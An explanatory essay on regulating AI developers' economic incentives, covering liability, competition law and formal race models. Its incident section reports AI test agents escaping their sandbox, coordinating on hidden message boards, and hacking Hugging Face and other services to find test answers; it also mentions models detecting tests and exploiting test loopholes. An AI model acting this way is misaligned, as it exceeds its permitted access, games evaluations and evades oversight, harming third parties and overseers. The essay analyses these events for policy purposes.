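# Regulating the economic incentives of AI developers to reduce hard-to-predict risks

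## Why developers' incentives matter when risks are hard to predict

A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and code and increasingly carry out long computer tasks by themselves. These companies compete for customers, staff and investment, and the first to reach a new capability can earn a great deal from it. If the new model then does damage that nobody foresaw, people outside the company bear much of it.

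Regulating developers' economic incentives means making harm more expensive for the developer or making a lead over competitors less profitable. The tools include taxes, liability law (the legal duty to pay for harm one causes), competition law, agreements to slow development, and subsidies for safety work. Lawmakers and scholars devised many of these tools for other purposes, such as lower consumer prices or fair pay for authors, and those tools relate only indirectly to AI risk.

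Regulators have reason to look beyond safety rules, the more familiar approach, partly because developers do not fully know what a new model will do.

### What developers cannot know in advance

The developer of an AI model chooses a numerical training objective and lets computers adjust billions or trillions of internal values until the model scores well on it, whereas programmers write ordinary software line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the research by more than 100 experts, explains why this makes a model's behaviour hard to predict. The objective captures only part of what the developer wants. For example, a model can predict the next word well without being accurate or helpful. Researchers often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Safety training may also fail on inputs unlike those it covered,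 and researchers have bypassed safeguards by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

Testing helps, but nobody can test every use of a model. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models that researchers tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of more reliable models. Some models can now tell a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in real use.

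Developers can anticipate some dangers. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because, after running their own tests, they could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. It is harder to guard against dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could break into software. It reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability and ran them in an environment without direct internet access. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the models had escaped this environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

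OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to training in May, when AI agents (models that act through software tools) that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another in a shared program for installing software. By the end of the month, one agent had reached the internet. Staff rebuilt the program in early July after an outage, which wiped the notes, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board. From 10 July they used passwords exposed on the public web and previously unknown software flaws to get into Hugging Face's servers, but the intrusion did not improve their test score. Much of this effort went into tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

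Nobody at OpenAI had planned for an improvised message board. One internal team saw agents using the board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not learn what that meant. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. By its own estimate, the current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Although the behaviour was unforeseen, the damage depended partly on fairly ordinary decisions about how much to watch and when to stop, which money and time pressure can affect. Whether they did so here is a guess, as OpenAI attributes the incident to training methods, gaps in monitoring and poor escalation of warnings.

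Stopping training was expensive for OpenAI. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models intended for release. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also had early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, which was another reason for caution. The new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the agents had hacked four services besides Hugging Face.

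OpenAI paused training again after a research model gained limited internet access in September, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then a review of past activity was finding many smaller cases, and the company has informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic and Meta also reported escapes from test environments, and the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own tests.

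OpenAI bore the cost of its pauses, while much of the benefit went to outsiders whose systems its agents might otherwise have entered. It paused anyway, so these incentives do not lead developers to ignore risk altogether. But developers may not stop as early, or for as long, as they would if they bore the full cost of a failure.

### The regulator's timing problem

A government can order developers to prevent a specific harm only if it knows what that harm is. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in 1980, writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, people have built their work around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies his account to AI. A few AI models already underlie services in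 healthcare, finance and education, so fixing or withdrawing one disrupts services in all these sectors.

Legislatures are also slow. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) pairs Collingridge's dilemma with what legal scholars call the pacing problem, the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Some governments' AI rules, for example, apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found that they can improve a model by letting it use more computing power while it works out an answer, which a training threshold does not count.

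Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice an "evidence dilemma" because early action may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Collingridge saw some hope of managing his own dilemma and favoured controls that adapt as evidence arrives.

### Rules about conduct and policies about payoffs

A conduct rule requires specific actions from the developer, such as running a certain test or not releasing a model that fails it. This works well for a danger that the regulator can name. If a rule in early 2026 had required developers to run hacking tests in a closed environment, OpenAI might well have complied, since it had tested its environment beforehand and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about.

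Regulating economic incentives changes how much developers gain or lose by rushing, but lets them decide how to reduce risks. A company that expects to pay for any harm its model causes has a reason to look for dangers that regulators haven't thought of. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) counts insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence among the ways to align financial incentives with desired outcomes.

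*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers of frontier AI know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, and the worst accidents could cause more harm than any company could pay for, which favours regulation. An earlier theoretical model, in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), found that neither instrument reduces risk to the right level on its own, and favoured using them together.

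### Four terms and a pizza chain

For years the American chain Domino's promised to deliver a pizza within 30 minutes or take three dollars off the price. Deseret News' *Domino's puts the brakes on 30-minute deliveries* (1993) credited the guarantee with making Domino's the largest pizza delivery business in the world. Chains that compete this way are in a **race**, in which each gains by arriving before its rivals as well as by making a good pizza. A chain's **head start** is the time by which it beats the others. The **prize** is the extra profit that goes only to the chain that ends up leading the market. If a hurrying driver hits somebody, the injury is an **externality**, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts.

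In December 1993 a St. Louis jury awarded nearly $79 million to Jean Kinder, whom a Domino's driver had injured in 1989. Less than a week later the company dropped its 30-minute delivery guarantee. Its founder, Tom Monaghan, said that managers had debated the policy for years and that the verdict "put it over the edge". The court had made rushed deliveries more expensive for Domino's, and the company changed its policy without any official having to prescribe a speed or a route.

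The size of the award probably mattered. Los Angeles Times' *Jury Award Ends Domino's 30-Minute Delivery Pledge* reports $750,000 in actual damages and $78 million in punitive damages. A chain with 5,400 stores could have paid the smaller sum many times over, and Domino's had already faced scores of lawsuits without giving up the guarantee.

In AI, the head start is how much sooner one developer reaches a capability or a market than the others, and the reward may be the leading position in a very large industry. The comparison with Domino's fails for the most extreme accidents. Traffic accidents are frequent enough for courts and companies to learn from them, and Domino's could be made to pay. A sufficiently bad AI accident might happen only once and leave nobody able to pay for the damage.

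### Why companies usually make safe products

Most companies that sell dangerous products take some care over them, even in competitive markets. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) attributed this to incentives from customers, liability and regulation, and argued that each was weaker for AI than for other products. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time.

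Customers avoid products they know are unsafe, or pay less for them. But few buyers can judge the safety of a complex AI model, just as passengers cannot inspect an aircraft's software. Waiting for accidents to show which models are unsafe is a poor option when an accident may be irreversible. The developer may not know whether its model is safe either, and an overconfident company will spend too little on safety even if it expects to pay for every harm. Policies that work through incentives can therefore give a company reason to search for dangers, but cannot guarantee that it finds them.

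Liability covers harm to people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' owners. A pedestrian can sue over a faulty brake, but suing over a general loss of trust in online information is much harder because no single company caused it, and people not yet born cannot sue at all. Regulation is also difficult because officials would need to understand the technology in detail and companies can move to countries with looser rules.

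Competition makes the problem worse because when one developer cuts its safety work to go faster, its rivals become less likely to finish first, which gives them a reason to cut theirs too. They may all end up in roughly the same competitive positions as before, but with riskier systems. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues argue that they do not race to the bottom in the same way because regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products.

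The argument holds only if developers benefit from being first, and the 2019 paper acknowledges that they may not. An early developer can lock in customers and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. A later one can copy the leader's research and enter a market whose customers and rules are better understood, and some studies find that latecomers often do better. The paper also treats companies as if they cared only about profit, which its authors did not believe, in order to analyse a pessimistic case.

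That was the position in 2019, when hardly any regulation dealt specifically with AI, and some of it had changed by 2026. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which set out how a company will manage the risks of more capable models. A few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law. But the 2019 diagnosis has held up fairly well. A company that delays a release for more testing still risks losing customers to a less cautious one. It remains unclear whether existing liability law suits AI, since a harm is hard to trace to one design choice and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users. There is little evidence on whether voluntary safety measures last. Market pressure was also missing in the July incident, because OpenAI's research prototype had no customers who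 could have punished the company by going elsewhere.

### Where each policy acts

Policies that change one part of a developer's incentive can leave the others unchanged. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a formal model to separate the pull of the prize from the externality. It also cites an objection by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others in the industry that a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead. The table sorts the main policies by the part of the incentive they act on.

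| Policy | Part of the incentive | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes, liability and insurance | Externality | The developer pays for more of the harm it causes or risks |
| Competition law | Prize and number of rivals | Limits on mergers and abuse of dominance affect how many companies race and what a leader can earn; cartel law restricts what they may agree |
| Pacing agreements and common rules on speed | Head start | Developers slow down together, so none of those bound gains a lead by hurrying |
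| Access requirements | Head start and prize | Rivals get data, models or findings sooner, so a lead is worth less |
| Windfall clauses (advance promises to give away part of very high profits) and other profit limits | Prize | The winner keeps less |
| Payment to creators | Cost of development | Licences and levies make AI more expensive to build or sell; the usual aim is fairness, and the link to risk is indirect |
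| Customer demands, subsidies and public development | Reward for safety | Careful work earns more or costs less, and a public developer can do without the prize |

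## How the race for a commercial prize speeds up development

Askell and colleagues (2019) explained in words why one developer's haste gives its rivals a reason to hurry. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already expressed that idea as a mathematical game, the first formal model of a race to build AI. The game can be solved by hand, and in it teams that dislike disasters still end up risking one. Gan's model, published in November 2026, adds time and money, and gives a formula for how much danger a developer will accept to finish a month sooner.

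### The first model of an AI race

In the 2013 game, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability s that AI works and the winner gets a payoff of 1. Otherwise it causes a disaster and everybody gets 0. A team that loses to a working AI gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

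Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them lowers its s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams keep cutting until the gain and the loss are equal, at

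s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes out above 1.

Safety is lower when there are more teams, when teams mind losing more (higher e), and when cutting corners matters more than skill (lower μ). With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team takes half of the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both took every precaution, each would do twice as well, because it would still win half the time and there would be no disaster. But a team that did this alone would win only one race in eight.

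Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information about capabilities usually increases the danger. In another two-team example, with e = 1 and μ = 2, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose complete safety. The formulas give a 33 percent chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both know everything. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, and such teams seldom win. With full information, a team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions even when both are very capable. However, when enmity is low and μ is small, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

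Later models limit how far this result counts against making developers more open. In the 2013 game, the team with the best score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a small lead raises a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private information, but full information is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead nearly decides the race. In less decisive races, full information helps because a team that is far behind can see this and stop cutting corners.

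They illustrate the damage secrecy can do with the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build intercontinental missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 of them to its own 40.

Whether firms race can also depend on how quickly they see that a rival has stopped, which is different from knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until they choose to stop for good. Every further step risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the extra profit no longer justifies the risk, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. If firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a long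 enough delay, there are also equilibria in which both race forever and disaster is certain.

But when firms are unsure whether their rival is rational, faster news can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first. The model fits what some executives have said in public. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed.

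### Adding time and money

The 2013 game does not include timing, so it cannot be used to measure the value of a delay. Gan's model follows N developers through a "takeoff period", which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's total computing power doubles every six months and is divided among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Each developer sets its research share once, at the start, while safety research always gets 5 percent. At full speed, with 50 percent going to research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

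Slowing down delays a developer less than one might expect. A developer that cuts its research share from 50 to 25 percent still finishes in about 22 months, because it has more computing power when it reaches the later stages.

The danger in the model is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Its hazard is the monthly rate at which it occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Some of the hazard comes from having a capable AI system in use and builds up month by month. The rest comes from training a stronger system with unknown properties. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces both parts from then on, and a year of it at the baseline rate cuts all later hazard to 36 percent of what it would have been.

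A slower developer has therefore learned more before it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends more months at that level. Gan combines the two effects in V, the value of a month, which is the total hazard that one more month of delay removes. At full speed, V is 8.3 percent a month, so a one-month delay would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent. In the baseline, V is largest for the fastest developers and shrinks as they slow down.

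| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of developers | 3 |
| r | Discount rate: the value a payoff loses by coming a month later | 0.25% a month |
| κ | Contest sensitivity: how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize | 0.075 a month |
| B | Stake: what each developer has at the end, whoever leads, if there is no catastrophe | Sets the scale |
| Π | Prize: the extra profit of the developer that ends up leading | 3 × B |
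| π | The prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB) | 0.5 |
| V | Value of a month: the hazard that one more month of delay removes | 8.3% a month at full speed |

Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by about 2.5. If three developers arrive at the same time, each has a one-in-three chance. If one arrives a year before the other two, its chance is 55 percent. The parameter κ sets how much the arrival date matters. At κ = 0 it would have no effect on who wins, and at a very high κ the first to arrive would almost certainly win.

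A developer that arrives in month T and has a chance p of winning the prize expects a payoff of

exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B).

H is the total hazard from all developers, so exp(−H) is the chance that no catastrophe happens. The second factor is smaller when the developer arrives later. A catastrophe at one company destroys the stake and the prize for every company, so even a selfish developer has some reason for caution.

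### Three hurdles for one month of delay

A developer agrees to wait another month only if V is large enough, and Gan calls this threshold the hurdle. A developer with a high hurdle turns down delays that would remove a good deal of hazard. The hurdle depends on who decides whether to wait and on how the prize is won.

Start with a common rule, a limit on speed that binds every developer equally. If the rule lets all of them finish a month earlier, the industry gets its money a month sooner, which is worth r. The total hazard rises by V. Somebody wins the prize either way, so the prize does not affect the choice. The industry prefers to slow down as long as V is above r, and the hurdle is

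**V = r**.

Now let each developer choose alone, but give away the prize in a lottery that ignores arrival dates. A developer that finishes a month earlier still gains r. It is responsible for one Nth of the industry's hazard, so its hurry adds V/N to the total. That extra V/N reduces the expected payoff of all N developers, but each developer counts only the damage to itself. It stops slowing down when V/N has fallen to r, so the hurdle is

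**V = Nr**.

With three developers the hurdle has tripled, and the whole increase comes from the externality.

In a race, the developer also improves its chance of winning. When all are level, each has a chance of 1/N, and arriving a month earlier than the others raises that chance by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Multiplying by Π and dividing by the payoff the developer could already expect, Π/N + B, gives a proportional gain of κ(N − 1)π/N. The developer now compares V/N with r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

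**V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π**.

In the baseline, a developer that arrives a month sooner gains 0.25 percent from earlier payment and 2.5 percent from better odds, for a total of 2.75 percent. The developer receives a third of V, the value of a month's delay, so it accepts the delay only if V is at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, V would need to be only 0.25 percent, so the threshold under racing is 33 times as high.

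The last term of the formula accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the difference, and the externality accounts for 0.5. The developers as a group get nothing for those 7.5 points, because any increase in one developer's chance of winning reduces its rivals' combined chances by the same amount, and the prize is the same size whoever wins it.

### From hurdles to catastrophe probabilities

The table shows the baseline outcomes. The second row is for a race in which each developer takes into account all the hazard that its own research adds, as it might under a perfect liability rule, but still competes for the prize.

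| Situation | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share (%) | Takeoff period (months) | Catastrophe probability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.3 | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Race without the externality | 2.75 | 3.1 | 37 | 33 |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75 | 0.33 | 55 | 12 |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

Developers who use only 0.06 percent of their computing power for research have almost stopped doing it. They finish only because their computing power has grown almost 3,000-fold after 69 months, so 0.06 percent of it is more than all the computing power they had at the start. This growth requires computing power to keep doubling every six months for nearly six years.

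A government might not have that long. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of policy proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. If Gan's common rule can delay completion by at most 12 months, it lowers the chance of catastrophe to 47 percent at best. Most of the fall from 75 to 6 percent therefore depends on waiting for years.

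The contest's share of that fall depends on whether the contest or the externality is removed first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability from 75 to 12 percent, which is 63 of the 69 points, or 91 percent of the fall. Removing the externality first lowers it to 33 percent, and the contest then accounts for the remaining 27 points, or 39 percent of the fall. The contest's average share over the two orders is about 65 percent.

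The order in which policies remove the two forces, competition for the prize and disregard for part of the hazard, matters because the forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard behaves as if all its gains from speed, including its better odds of winning, were three times as large. Either force alone supports little research, and only the two together produce a race at 50 percent. In this scenario, a policy that removed one force would bring most of the improvement, and a second policy aimed at the other would add less than it would have alone.

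### Where the numbers come from

None of these percentages is an estimate of what real developers will do. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from an example by the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". The project said it was highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. In the same example, a strict safety regime might reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan uses this figure to set how quickly safety research reduces the risk, by assuming that a 12-month pause would have the same effect. The AI Futures Project did not make that assumption.

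The formula itself depends much less on these inputs. Later sections use it to show which quantity a policy changes, not to forecast. For example, mergers change N, and a cap on the winner's profits changes π.

The size of the contest term is especially doubtful because nobody has measured κ. Gan assumed that racing developers put 50 percent of their computing power into research, then chose the κ that makes this the best choice for each of them. The 7.5 points are the part of the assumed speed that discounting and the externality do not explain. If developers hurry for some other reason, such as an executive's conviction that rivals would be less careful with the technology, this method attributes that speed to competition for the prize. Gan also had to assume π, the size of the prize, because only the product of κ and π affects the hurdle, so the fit cannot separate them.

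The 50 percent can be roughly checked against one frontier developer's accounts for 2026. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, according to those accounts, at least 73 percent of the developer's spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. The comparable share in the baseline is 55 percent, counting safety research. Fitting the race to a research share of 75 percent would raise the catastrophe probability from 75 to 79 percent and leave the contest's part of the gap almost unchanged, so the exact figure matters fairly little.

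### When the danger is smaller or the takeoff is shorter

The results depend more on the assumed level of danger. Gan also fits the model to a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, which matches the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance of an AI takeover by 2100. The racing hurdle then falls to 1.7 percent a month, which is about seven times the hurdle under the common rule, down from 33 times. Removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if it is removed before the externality and 20 percent if it is removed after, for an average of 44 percent. The externality is therefore the larger cause, which strengthens the case for charging developers for harm relative to shrinking the prize.

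Surveys of AI researchers give still lower figures, with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, which seems right because the surveys also cover futures in which development is slow. But the baseline no longer holds if the probability is below about 12 percent, because we should then expect developers to hurry even without a prize to win. At 10 percent, for example, the value of a month at full speed is 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent hurdle that developers would have without any contest.

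The calibration also fails when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of κ then makes 50 percent research the best choice. The same 75 percent danger is packed into fewer months, so each month at a given capability level is more dangerous and moving through it quickly avoids more of the danger. In the baseline, one more month of delay at full speed removes 10.8 percent of the hazard through extra safety knowledge and adds back 2.6 percent through longer exposure. With a nine-month takeoff, the figures are 11.0 and 6.4 percent, so waiting helps much less. A developer whose rivals put half their computing power into research would then do better either slowing almost to zero or going as fast as it can.

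This is a serious gap, because the AI Futures Project's own forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months. The race is also no less intense when the takeoff is short. If κ stays at its baseline value and the takeoff lasts nine months at full speed, developers put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows, and finish in seven months.

### Who and what the model leaves out

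Developers in the model care only about what they own at the end, not about the revenue they earn along the way, the benefits to their customers, or the harm that a catastrophe does to everybody else. The common rule is therefore the best one for the developers' joint profits, and a government would probably choose differently. It would have reason to prefer a faster rule because customers lose when better AI models arrive later, but also a slower one because people outside the industry would suffer in a catastrophe. The model cannot determine which of these effects is larger.

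Gan's companion paper adds customers back to the model. A regulator decides how a single developer divides its computing power, subject to a limit on the services customers may lose and a maximum delay of 12 months. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, especially early in the takeoff period, reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent if customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during takeoff. That probability is still far above the 6 percent under the common rule.

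The developers in Gan's model also choose their speed once and never react to one another. In reality, a company can speed up in response to a rival, and the threat of this might deter both from speeding up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances at its own steady pace, and the hazard depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research.

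When the hazard is low, the firms always race in equilibrium, where each firm's plan is its best reply to the other's. At an intermediate hazard, they may race or they may both keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. When the hazard is high enough, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race, and a leader will pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Since both firms care only about their own profits, a very dangerous technology might produce some restraint without any regulation, which Gan's setup cannot show. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that starts racing can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

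All of these models assume that companies calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead reports an experiment in which pairs of people competed in a simple race. In each round, players chose either a safe move, which advanced them one step, or an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe moves also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

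The researchers had predicted in advance that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk would explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players often chose the unsafe move even at 90 percent.

A further analysis of 338 players found that they were more likely to make an unsafe move after their opponent made one. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this pattern was weaker and was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them. The extra money for an unsafe move probably also explains some of the haste. An externality cannot explain any of it, because the setback fell only on the player who took the risk.

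## Releasing too early or waiting too long: theory and evidence

In Gan's model, a developer that builds more slowly has more safety knowledge when it reaches each dangerous stage. A developer also has to choose when to release what it has built, and waiting to release has a drawback because some faults appear only once the public uses the product. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this choice in *AI Safety and Competition* and find that competition can make companies release too early or wait too long.

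### Testing in private or learning in public

The first case has a single firm and two periods. The firm's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe technology earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period it is on the market. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe in the period of its release, and the firm then pays L, which may be much less than the harm to society. If the firm releases in the first period, it learns whether the technology is safe and can withdraw it before the second. If it waits, it spends the first period testing. The test never raises a false alarm, but it detects an unsafe technology only with probability β.

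Releasing the technology for one period is worth, on average,

E = (1 − λ) − λL.

A firm that waits gives up E now. In the second period it does worse than an early releaser only if its technology is unsafe and the test missed it, which happens with probability λ(1 − β) and costs L. When either choice would be profitable, the firm therefore prefers early release if

E + δλ(1 − β)L > 0,

where δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. A firm may release at once even when E is negative, because it learns more from the public than from the test. If the periods count equally, a test that catches less than half of unsafe technologies never changes the decision, and the firm releases either at once or not at all. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models exploit loopholes in the tests, which amounts to a lower β.

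All this assumes that the firm can withdraw an unsafe technology. If it cannot, what it learns from the release comes too late to use, so waiting is always better when E is negative.

### How a race can start that neither firm wants

Adding a second firm with its own technology introduces a correlation, ρ, between the two technologies' risks. At ρ = 0 the risks are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. Choi and colleagues expect AI models to have similar faults because developers use similar methods and build many systems on the same few models.

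Two firms that release in the same period split the market and any losses equally. If one releases first and its technology proves safe, it keeps a share k of more than half the market when the other follows. Choi and colleagues attribute this advantage to customer lock-in, the data an early firm collects from its users, and its use of its own AI to help build the next model.

The table applies the model's formulas to three examples, with L = 1 and equal weight on both periods. It gives each firm's expected profit over both periods, as a percentage of what a monopolist with a safe technology earns in one period. In the first two rows, λ is 55 percent and k is 80 percent. In the third, both are 60 percent.

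| Example | Both release early | Both wait | Release while the rival waits | Wait while the rival releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated risks, perfect test | 29.9 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 28.8 |
| Identical risks, perfect test | 17.5 | 22.5 | 26.0 | 9.0 |
| Identical risks, test misses one unsafe technology in four | 10.0 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 16.0 |

With unrelated risks and a perfect test, both firms do best if both wait, and neither gains by releasing early if it is sure the other will wait. But a firm that expects its rival to release should release too, because it then gets 29.9 points instead of 28.8. Both may therefore release early just because each expects the other to, which leaves each 5 points worse off than if both had waited. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the fear of missing out.

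In this example, the fear comes from a difference in expected losses. A head start is worth the same whether or not the rival releases, but a firm that shares the market from the beginning bears only half of the expected loss in the first period. Halving the loss makes sense if harm grows with the number of customers, but much less if a single copy of a model could do the damage.

When the risks are identical, a firm earns more by releasing early whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore release early and earn 17.5 each, although each would have earned 22.5 if both had waited. Similar risks encourage early release because a head start is valuable only if the rival's technology is also safe. If the rival's technology is unsafe, the rival drops out and leaves the whole market to the other firm anyway. Both technologies are safe 45 percent of the time if their risks are identical, but only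 20 percent of the time if they are unrelated. In both examples, one period of testing would have caught every unsafe technology before it reached the public.

### Waiting for a rival to run the experiment

In the third example, the firms have the opposite problem and wait too long. The test now misses a quarter of unsafe technologies, but since the risks are identical, a firm can learn everything it needs by watching its rival's release. Each firm therefore does better by waiting, whatever the other does. Both wait and earn 6.9, although they could have earned 10.0 by releasing together.

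Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, meaning less entry than would maximize the firms' combined profits. But society is better off when neither firm releases early if a catastrophe would do enough harm to everyone else and the second period doesn't count for much more than the first. In that case, the public benefits when each firm waits for the other to run the experiment. Choi and colleagues also derive the level of liability at which the firms' joint interest matches society's.

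### Three ranges of danger

With L = 1 and equal periods, releasing for one period loses money on average when λ is above 50 percent. Below that, both firms release immediately, as they would if they coordinated. If the first firm to release keeps 75 percent of the market, competition leads to premature release when λ is between 50 and 60 percent. Between 60 and 73 percent, firms may instead hold back in the hope that the other will release first. Above 73 percent, neither firm releases early, whether they compete or cooperate.

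A larger advantage for the first firm extends the range in which premature release can occur, but never beyond 67 percent. These ranges show only which problem can occur. Whether it does depends on the quality of the test and how similar the technologies are. The ranges also exclude races driven only by the fear of missing out, which can happen in the middle range too, and even between firms with unrelated risks.

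As in Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms that can change speed, companies hold back without any regulation if the danger is great enough. They release too early when the danger is moderate and each firm has a fair chance of avoiding a catastrophe. How much danger is moderate depends on what a catastrophe would cost the firm. If its liability were nine times its profit per period, releasing would lose money once λ reached 10 percent, rather than 50 percent.

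Better tests make waiting more attractive, but they do not reliably prevent early release. Where the head start is very valuable relative to the risk, each firm still releases early. Two firms acting together would now wait for the test results, so better tests widen the gap between what the firms do and what would serve them both. The model does not include extra spending on making the technology safe, which competition could also affect.

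### Safe and unsafe moves in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment used a simpler game than either model, but it shows how people behave when a rival may overtake them. Each player represented a company. In every round, the players earned 1 token each if both chose the safe move and 2 each if both chose the unsafe move. If only one chose the unsafe move, that player got 2.4 tokens and the other got 0.6. At the end, the player who had advanced further won 100 tokens, worth £2, and tied players shared them, but a winner who suffered a setback lost everything.

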